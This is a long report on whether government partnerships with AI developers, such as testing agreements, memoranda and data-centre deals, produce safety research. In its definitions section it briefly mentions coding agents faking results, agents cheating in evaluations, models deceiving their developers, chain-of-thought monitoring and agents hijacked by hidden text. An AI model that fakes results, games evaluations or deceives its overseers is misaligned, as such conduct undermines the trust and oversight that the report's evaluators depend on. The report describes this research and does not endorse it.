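# Do government partnerships with AI companies produce safety research?

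## What the partnerships are and what counts as safety research

Government partnerships with AI companies are agreements between a state and a developer, a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. A government may want to examine a model before its public release, use it in public offices, or attract data centres. A developer may want a large customer, chips and permits, or advice from experts on weapons and cyberattacks. Britain and the United States began making such agreements in 2023 and 2024, and officials presented the early ones as a contribution to AI safety. It is hard to find out how much safety research the partnerships have produced, because they differ a great deal and much of the work is not public.

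### Three kinds of partnership

Under a testing agreement, a developer lets a government institute examine its models, often before release. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

A general memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of intent about using AI in government and growing the economy. It usually has no legal force. Britain signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 to explore how the company's Claude assistant could improve access to public services, as ITPro reported in *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*.

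The remaining partnerships are compute deals and centres of excellence. In a compute deal, the parties agree to build, finance or share the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. For example, the U.S. Department of Commerce has authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. An export approval is not itself a partnership, but a Gulf data centre that relies on American chips cannot go ahead without one. A centre of excellence is a jointly branded centre for research, training or adoption.

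Counting memoranda of understanding reveals very little about how much research anyone did, because the term covers different kinds of agreement. The first American testing agreements were memoranda of understanding, and so is an agreement on research between the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Google DeepMind. The categories also overlap. When Anthropic signed its memorandum on public services, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would also keep working with UK AISI to research and evaluate what its models can do.

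### From Bletchley to CAISSI

Government testing of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, first received international backing at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The participants agreed on a plan for testing models before and after deployment, and the UK government announced that states would have a role where national security, safety or society was at stake. Until then, developers alone had judged whether their models were safe, and the UK government (2023) presented the plan as a move away from that. Governments also aimed to fund their own testing and safety research and to share results with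 one another where relevant.

None of this was binding. Information Age reported in *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* that China did not sign and that a new AI Safety Institute would handle the British part of the testing, drawing on expertise from the defence and national security community.

The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 29 August 2024 it announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each memorandum as setting up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies were also to research together how to evaluate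 capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest ways the companies could make their models safer.

Both institutes changed their names. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, in the same round of announcements as the Anthropic memorandum. ITPro described the new focus as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with less attention to privacy. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's mission still explicitly includes alignment.

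The change in Washington went further, at least on paper. In late May 2025 the Trump administration apparently meant to keep the word "safety" in the institute's name. Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI six duties, including making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI was also to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary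 regulation" by foreign governments.

FedScoop judged that CAISI's primary role was more or less the same as before it was renamed. That seems right for evaluation. The taskforce on national security testing that the institute set up under its old name kept growing, and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It is less clear for alignment. The words "safety" and "alignment" don't appear in CAISI's six duties, and the one duty that touches on covert, malicious behaviour by AI systems concerns adversaries' systems. CAISI could still study such behaviour in American models under its general remit for collaborative research, but none of the duties requires it to.

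During 2026 American policy moved back towards testing. CAISI signed the three new agreements in May, and Axios reported that it had by then renegotiated the two from 2024 to fit its new instructions. In June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

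The second American renaming was a matter of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the new term has the same scope as the old one, because the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law. By the following day, NIST had changed the heading of *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page it had first posted nine years earlier. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The exact day the center was renamed is uncertain, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had used the new name by 12 October, so the change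 most likely came within two weeks of the order.

NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties for the centre. They match the June 2025 duties almost word for word, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. Because the parent agency and the duties carried over, this report calls the body CAISI for all years.

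### Alignment research, evaluation and safeguards work

Safety research is work whose main aim is to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. The definition specifies the main aim because the same experiment can serve safety, sales and national rivalry at once. Finding, measuring and reducing harm all appear in the AI Security Institute's account of its own mission.

Alignment research is work on making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and on detecting when it does not. For example, researchers might give a coding agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) a job it cannot finish, see whether it admits this or fakes a result, and then look for a way to train it to be more honest. Alignment research overlaps with ordinary product development, because a model that follows instructions better is safer in some respects and also easier to sell. A study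 counts as alignment research if its purpose is to find or prevent behaviour that nobody intended, which excludes routine improvements to a chatbot's manners.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as CAISI's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Cyber evaluations are hard to classify as safety research because their results have several uses. When testers ask a model to find a flaw in a piece of software and break in through it, defenders learn what attackers will soon be able to do. The developer also learns how good its product is at programming, and an intelligence service may learn that it has a new tool.

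UK AISI published a comparison of this type and found that two Chinese models with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This counts as safety research because the length of the gap is roughly how much warning defenders get before a dangerous skill becomes widely available. CAISI's duty to assess the state of international AI competition is harder to count as safety research. Testers could run the same tasks for it, but if the purpose is to see who is winning, reducing harm is not the main aim. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal offices buy AI. Buyers want to know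 about a product's dangers, but they mostly want to know whether it works.

Safeguards work means testing and strengthening the measures that stop people from misusing a model. Typically, testers try to trick a model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. Work on the security of AI agents serves both safety and commercial goals. CAISI has asked for public comment on how to deploy agents securely. An agent that a stranger can hijack with a few lines of hidden text is dangerous and hard to sell to customers such as banks, so developers have a reason to fix it even without government help.

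The three parts also overlap. For example, CAISI's research blog has a post on agents that cheat in evaluations. Cheating is a problem for evaluators because it makes their measurements unreliable, and it is also an example of a model doing something its users didn't intend. The work can go under either label, as long as it is counted only once.

### Five steps from a promise to a change

A partnership can do well at one thing and badly at another, so it helps to ask how far it has got along a line of five steps:

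1. A government and a developer sign a promise.
2. The developer gives access to a model, to data or to its staff.
3. Researchers do the work.
4. They publish the results.
5. Because of the results, a developer changes a model, or somebody in a company or a government changes a decision.

A partnership can stall after any of these steps. If a memorandum has no legal force, an institute has no remedy when a developer releases a model before sharing it. Access may come too late or be too limited. Testers who get three days with the version ordinary customers use can run their standard tests and not much else. Finished work may go unpublished because it contains a developer's trade secrets, would teach readers how to do harm, or embarrasses somebody. A published result may change nothing, particularly if it appears after the model is on sale.

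The steps don't always happen in order either. In 2024 the American institute planned to send Anthropic and OpenAI private suggestions, which would go from the third step to the fifth without publication. If testers find a flaw in a safeguard and the developer fixes it before release, the partnership has made a model safer without producing a paper.

This is why a lack of published research does not show that no research was done. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped appearing (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The halt was either incomplete or temporary, since NIST's list of the centre's output includes items under the CAISI name. Among them is draft guidance, open for comment until 22 February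 2027, on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using AI. But guidance on how to test is not a test result, and outsiders cannot tell from a list of publications whether testing continued during the gap in reports. Still, a partnership should not get credit for work that may have been done in secret. Where only the parties could know what happened, the outcome should be recorded as "unknown", and one party's statement that the work was valuable is weak evidence that it was.

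Some published work might have been done even without the partnership. Developers already test their own models and describe the tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Governments can also do a fair amount without developers' permission. DeepSeek and Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, put the weights of their models online, so CAISI could test them without an agreement with either company. Several of the most visible items on CAISI's list are assessments of such models. These are at least partly safety research by a government body, but they aren't evidence of what partnerships with American developers produce.

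Two narrower categories of study give stronger evidence that a partnership produced the research. A joint study has authors from both a government body and a developer. In an access-dependent study, a government body needed models or data that the developer does not offer the public. Even an access-dependent study is incomplete proof, since the developer might otherwise have run the same tests itself or hired a private evaluator. Before crediting the partnership with the result, one would want to know what the government staff had that the developer or a private evaluator lacked, such as classified knowledge of weapons or the freedom to report something the developer would have preferred to leave out.

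## What the signed agreements promise

Britain has published more of its agreements with developers than the United States has. In 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that contains UK AISI, published three memoranda in full: *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* in February, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July, and *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December. All three are short. The Anthropic text has about 350 words, and the Google DeepMind text, the longest, has a little over 700. The Australian Government (2026) also published in full the memorandum it signed with Anthropic on 1 April 2026.

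For most other agreements, outsiders have to rely on summaries, usually written by the parties. On the day DSIT released the Google DeepMind memorandum, UK AISI announced a separate research memorandum with the same company. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes it briefly. The company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), is longer and differs in some details. In May 2026 UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft in a three-paragraph notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers that agreement and the company's new one with CAISI.

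Canada signed a memorandum in August 2025 with Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) states that the memorandum's purpose is to build up the Canadian AI industry and the government's internal AI services. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* reports that the agreement is non-binding, and The Logic's *Ottawa will look at Cohere’s tools* reports that Ottawa committed no money.

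No American testing agreement appears to have been published in full. This includes the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, their renegotiated versions, and the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Most of what outsiders know comes from two press releases, one from August 2024 and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, of 5 May 2026. The second release mentions the renegotiated versions in a single sentence that doesn't name the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original memoranda as not legally binding.

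### The terms side by side

The percentages below are shares of the words in each full text, excluding headings, signatures and closing legal terms. Where only a summary is public, the entry is based on the parties' stated purpose.

| Agreement and source | Legal force | Share on safety | Access before release | Who may publish | What the state gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025, text from DSIT | Not binding | 12% | No access clause | No clause | Joint work on online public services |
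| UK–OpenAI, July 2025, text from DSIT | Not binding | 16% | No access clause | No clause | Help finding uses in government and a part in infrastructure plans |
| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025, text from DSIT | Not binding; runs for 36 months | 24% | "Priority technical access", no timing | No clause | A possible Gemini offer to departments; support for automated laboratories |
| UK AISI–Google DeepMind research memorandum, December 2025, summary from Isaac and Larter | Not stated | Nearly all | Shared models, no timing | Joint publications | Staff expertise and joint research |
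| UK AISI–Microsoft, May 2026, summary from Microsoft | Not stated | All | Joint testing, no timing | Not stated | Expertise in testing and national security |
| US–Anthropic and US–OpenAI, August 2024, summary from NIST | Not binding | All | Yes, for major new models | Not stated | Feedback on possible safety improvements |
| US–Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026, summary from NIST | Not stated | Most; part concerns international competition | Yes | Not stated | One point of contact, expert testers, classified facilities |
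| Australia–Anthropic, April 2026, text from Australian Government | No legal effect | 12% | No access clause | No clause | Cooperation on infrastructure and public-service use |
| Canada–Cohere, August 2025, summary from BetaKit | Not binding | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Possible use of Cohere's tools in public offices |

Google DeepMind's 24% is overstated because it includes a sentence about using AI to defend British networks, which is cybersecurity work, not research into harm from AI systems. Without that sentence, the share falls to about 18%.

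But the low shares are weak evidence about how much research is done. UK AISI was already working with all three companies before DSIT signed these memoranda. DSIT also tied the OpenAI and Google DeepMind memoranda to its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and it mainly wanted better public services, infrastructure and science from the two companies.

The Canadian case is similar. In June 2025, two months before the memorandum, Cohere announced a partnership with the Canadian government that included research with Canada's AI Safety Institute, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The August announcement does not mention this research.

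### "May include" and "priority technical access"

The three British texts differ more in their verbs than in their word counts. In the OpenAI memorandum, the company and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks. Everything specific follows the words "may include": a larger partnership with UK AISI, a programme for sharing technical information, help for the rest of government in understanding new models, safety research, and work on safeguards. The wording on research is weaker still, because the parties may only be "exploring" it. OpenAI could do none of these things and still comply with the memorandum. The parts on public services and infrastructure also use "will" and then "may", so the memorandum doesn't treat safety worse than these other subjects.

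Anthropic's memorandum is firmer but just as hard to check. Under it, DSIT and Anthropic "will continue" a research collaboration that already ran through UK AISI. The memorandum doesn't describe what that collaboration involved in February 2025, so an outsider can't tell whether later work continues it.

Google DeepMind committed to more. The company "will deepen" its work with UK AISI and exchange technical information about signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. It will also give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The safety promises in this memorandum are firmer than several of the commercial ones. For example, Google DeepMind "may offer" engineers to government departments and will only "explore" selling them a version of Gemini, its family of models.

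The phrase "priority technical access" is ambiguous. The memorandum sets no date by which the institute must receive a model. "Priority" could mean ahead of the public, other governments, or just other outside researchers. "Technical" could mean a version without safeguards, or the same interface that paying customers use, with higher limits. British scientists are also to get "priority access" to research tools such as AlphaGenome, where the phrase plainly has nothing to do with safety testing. Even the strongest of the British texts does not explicitly promise pre-deployment access.

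The two accounts of the separate research memorandum differ slightly on what Google DeepMind will share. Isaac and Larter list "proprietary models, data and ideas", while the UK AI Security Institute mentions only data and ideas. This may just be loose drafting, since the wider memorandum covers model access anyway. Both accounts list research on AI's economic effects and on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, to check its alignment. The company also lists "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows instructions correctly but still acts against its user's wellbeing. The institute called its own list "initial", so this topic may simply have been added later. Chain-of-thought monitoring is clearly alignment research, but the economic work, which simulates real tasks to help predict changes in the labour market, is at best on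 the edge of safety research.

The main safety item in the Australian memorandum is "technical exchanges and collaborations", which appears in a list of ways the parties "intend to cooperate". Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" to work with Australian universities, including on safety research. The wording on data centres is firmer, and says Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's expectations for AI infrastructure. This is probably the commitment in the document that could embarrass the company later if it isn't kept.

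The verbs in an agreement determine whether anyone could ever point to a failure, even if no court will enforce it. For example, a developer can fail to provide access, but it is nearly impossible to fail to explore something. The verbs don't by themselves make developers more likely to do what they agreed to.

### Publication and what the state gives in return

None of the agreements that are public in full has a clause on who may publish findings. The only information on this is in the two accounts of the Google DeepMind research memorandum, which both mention joint publications. The company has a say over joint papers because they need both sides' agreement, but this leaves open what happens if UK AISI wants to publish something alone and the company objects.

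Talks between developers and private evaluators show what such a clause might contain. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish. The companies feared for their trade secrets and worried, among other things, that evaluators working inside a company could carry information to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. A month earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should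 be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

Government testers may well have settled the same problem on different terms, since they already handle classified material, but the published memoranda don't show how. The British memoranda are all "without prejudice" to binding agreements, which leaves room for separate contracts. A company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without a confidentiality agreement, so the working terms (how many days, on whose computers, who reads the draft) are probably in unpublished documents.

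The texts are also vague about what the state provides in return, and they don't commit public money. DSIT and Google DeepMind wrote that their memorandum creates no financial commitments and will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for contracts. They added that they don't intend any activity that could create a conflict of interest in future purchasing. The Australian memorandum rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions. The earlier British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are more loosely worded. They do "not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which reads mostly as an assurance that signing won't exclude the company from later sales.

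The state does offer companies opportunities to take part in its projects. After signing the Anthropic memorandum, DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic described the job as building on the memorandum. This suggests that a company can gain something from a document with no financial commitments, though it doesn't show that the memorandum decided the choice or that DSIT broke its procurement rules. OpenAI's memorandum raises the prospect of taking part in AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has set aside for data centres, but that doesn't mean anyone built what the parties discussed.

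The agreements also promise governments things other than safety work. In both of its memoranda, Anthropic offers its Economic Index, data on how people use its models, to help officials follow AI's effect on the economy. Google DeepMind will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

The American testing agreements involve a different exchange, in which the state supplies expertise that a company can't easily buy. Microsoft wrote that testing for national security risks depends on knowledge "uniquely held" by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with. In its work with CAISI, Microsoft is to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a system. Microsoft also promised to share what it learns, but didn't say when or in what form.

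### What is known of the American terms

The American summaries are clearer about timing than any British text. The 2026 agreements, like the 2024 memoranda, allow evaluation before a model's public release and further assessment afterwards. No public document specifies how long before release the developer must provide the model, or whether it must wait for the results before releasing it.

In the May 2026 release, NIST also said that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. A tester who asks an ordinary chatbot how to make a nerve agent mostly learns how good the chatbot is at refusing. With the safeguards off, the tester can find out what a criminal could get from the model after bypassing its safeguards or stealing it. NIST was describing a practice, though, and didn't say whether the agreements require developers to supply such versions, or for which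 models. "Frequently" also means that sometimes it doesn't happen. The British memoranda don't mention the subject.

The confidentiality terms are unknown. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part, so some results will presumably never be public, even if the company wants to publish them.

The description of the work changed between the two releases. In 2024 the joint research was to cover "capabilities and safety risks". The word "safety" does not appear in the body of the May 2026 release. CAISI is now to assess capabilities and risks related to national security, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and give the government a clear view of international AI competition. Testing whether a model helps people make bioweapons fits both descriptions. Research on whether a model deceives its developers easily fits the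 2024 description. To include it under the 2026 description, someone would have to argue that it is a security question, though that argument isn't hard to make.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, adds a second set of American terms to those in CAISI's agreements. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models. Developers could give the government a model for "up to 30 days" before passing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access and that the government helps to choose. The phrase sets no minimum, so on its face a single day would be enough. The access is subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework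 for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmark. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the benchmark measures advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but inclined to mislead its users would apparently fall outside the framework.

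The framework is secret. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was finished and unclassified, but that the administration would not "broadcast" it, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials blacked out nearly all of the 132 pages in the first batch of records.

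On 30 October the government withheld the rest of what it had found, 30 records totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. One record is the framework, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July 2026. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and an exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice. The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the document was unclassified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

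Another 28 of the withheld records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The government called their contents commercially confidential because the names come from customer lists it had received in confidence. So it seems that companies propose partners from their own customers and officials approve them. The earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before the framework was finished.

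Protect Democracy's lawsuit wouldn't make CAISI's testing agreements public, even if the group won completely. It asked for the framework, its participants and legal basis, and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software flaws. NIST, which CAISI is part of, isn't a defendant.

### What a non-binding text can still do

None of the agreements published in full is legally binding, and neither were the two 2024 American memoranda. They are still useful, partly for administrative reasons. With a memorandum in place, a company's staff know which office to call, and government officials have standing to ask for the next model. The US government has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, and Google DeepMind's memorandum keeps its arrangement with UK AISI going for 36 months. Without such arrangements, each new model could require a new negotiation, perhaps after the people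 involved in the last one had changed jobs.

Voluntary arrangements have also led to changes in products. NIST (2025) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both described security improvements they made after research and evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI. No law required either company to take part or fix anything.

It is harder to say how much of this resulted from the signed agreements. According to Isaac and Larter, Google DeepMind had been letting UK AISI test its most capable models since November 2023, two years before the memorandum that mentions "priority technical access". In that case, the memorandum recorded an existing practice and perhaps made it a little harder to end. Governments, as well as companies, abandon voluntary terms. CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements, and outsiders learned of it afterwards from a passing mention in a press release.

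A company that breaks a public promise to a government can also expect its reputation to suffer, with bad headlines and awkward questions from customers. This pressure only works if somebody knows what the company promised and notices that it didn't deliver. The OpenAI memorandum contains hardly any promises whose breach anyone could notice. Outsiders don't know what companies promised in CAISI's agreements or under the White House framework, so only the government can hold companies to those promises.

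The American government can press companies to participate by stronger means than embarrassment. By its own terms, the June order does not authorize a mandatory licensing or preclearance scheme. But *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, predicted that participation would be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive to Anthropic. Within ninety minutes, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was suspended worldwide, according to Protect Democracy. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy is a plaintiff and has an interest in the dispute, but if its account is right, other developers had a strong reason to participate.

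Britain has much less leverage over American companies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked for American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Anthropic's refusal as its second within a month. Neither company's published memorandum contains an access promise that withholding a model would break. DSIT could at least cite the access promise in Google DeepMind's agreement if that company withheld a model.

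## What compute deals and centres of excellence pay for

The published memoranda don't commit any public money, but the compute deals announced around them run to tens of billions of dollars. Nearly all of that money goes on buildings, chips and electricity. A compute deal could still support safety research if the parties set aside some computing time for it or also set up a centre that employs safety researchers.

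### Stargate in the United Arab Emirates

OpenAI for Countries is OpenAI's programme for governments that want "sovereign AI", which roughly means AI run on computers inside their own borders. Its biggest project abroad is in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, the largest of its kind outside the United States. (A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt.) The Emirati company G42 leads the group of American and Emirati firms building it.

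The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Larry Ellison of Oracle, one of the partners, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Using AI this widely doesn't require anyone to study whether the models are safe.

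Control of the chips gave the United States a strong bargaining position. The Straits Times reported that, in return for access to them, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The reported terms don't include testing, safety research or computing time for outside researchers. Washington may have made security demands in private, such as rules on who can enter the buildings, but those would mainly protect the chips and models from theft.

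Construction has progressed despite a war. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that officials were redesigning the campus, would probably move most of it to other sites around the country, and were considering air defences and underground halls. G42 said work was progressing as planned. On 8 December, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. That is a fifth of Stargate UAE's capacity and 4% of the planned campus's.

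Emirati money may also go directly to OpenAI. The company signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public-sector uses, and regional funds were reportedly in talks to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. A state that owns part of a developer might get more information from it than an ordinary customer. It would also lose money if a safety problem delayed the developer's next model.

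There is no known alignment or evaluation study from Stargate UAE. Its computers have only just been installed, so it would be early to expect one, but there is also no sign that anyone has planned one.

### Britain's unbuilt data centres

Stargate UK was a much smaller project. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, a British cloud company, announced it in September 2025 during President Trump's state visit. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* linked the project to the memorandum the company had signed with the British government two months earlier. OpenAI promised only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 later, which means it would consider buying computing capacity that somebody else had built.

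On 9 April 2026 OpenAI paused the project, saying it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) reports this statement and adds that the company was cutting back its spending plans before selling shares to the public. The energy complaint has some basis, since industrial electricity in Britain costs roughly four times as much as in the United States or Norway, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026).

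But the project seems to have had little substance from the start. Nobody had applied for planning permission at its main site, Cobalt Park near Newcastle, and the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited. According to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the Guardian's investigation, *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), £20 billion of the £30 billion "potential" investment that the government advertised was hypothetical. People familiar with the planning told the Guardian that officials had hurried Nscale and OpenAI into an agreement because they wanted a big announcement for the visit. Nscale said that its chief commercial officer had been to the area.

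Nscale's other large project, a £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, has also struggled. Nscale had promised 23,040 Nvidia chips there by early 2027, but in March 2026 a Guardian reporter found a working scaffolding yard on the site and no sign of construction. Microsoft had agreed to rent computing capacity at Loughton but confirmed on 19 October that it had pulled out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026) reported that the site may not get grid power until the 2030s. Nscale says it is still committed to the project.

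Both projects belonged to a package of £31 billion that American technology companies pledged around the state visit. Most of it was for infrastructure, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. The part closest to safety research was the Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum the two governments signed at the same time, which mentioned joint AI research and shared AI standards. Talks on the deal broke down and restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood found that it had only partly revived by October, with disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules still unresolved.

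Nobody in government was checking whether the companies kept their promises, and DSIT admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". The Next Web reported that DSIT had also issued a press release about an unsigned £1.9 billion contract with Nscale. Announced totals are therefore poor evidence even of spending on data centres. Nobody has reported any safety research from Stargate UK, which would struggle to produce any because it has no computers.

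In July 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a data centre near Narvik with a planned capacity of 230 megawatts, with Nscale and the industrial group Aker. The partners promised priority access for Norwegian start-ups and scientific researchers. Safety researchers could in principle have used that access, but none of it was promised specifically for safety research.

### The Genesis Mission

American programmes for public research give companies a different role. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Energy Department is to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a single platform, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in investments, then agreements with 24 organisations,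 including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

The mission's subjects are scientific discovery, energy and national security. Building a model that designs better batteries or predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor isn't safety research, though the model may be valuable. The order's security rules, such as those on who may use the platform and how it protects data, reduce the risk of theft. They don't require anyone to study whether the models pursue what their users intend, although a laboratory that lets an AI agent run experiments would have good reason to.

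The Energy Department also has expertise that safety researchers need and can't get elsewhere, particularly on nuclear weapons. Its National Nuclear Security Administration worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that separates harmless questions about nuclear science from worrying ones. This safeguards work didn't require a compute deal. It grew out of testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, and Anthropic announced it in August 2025, three months before Genesis began.

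### Computing time for safety researchers

The US National Science Foundation started the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in January 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 private and non-profit partners. It gives academics access to computers, data and models that their universities can't afford. Its first call for proposals covered work on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, including testing methods, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and resistance to attack.

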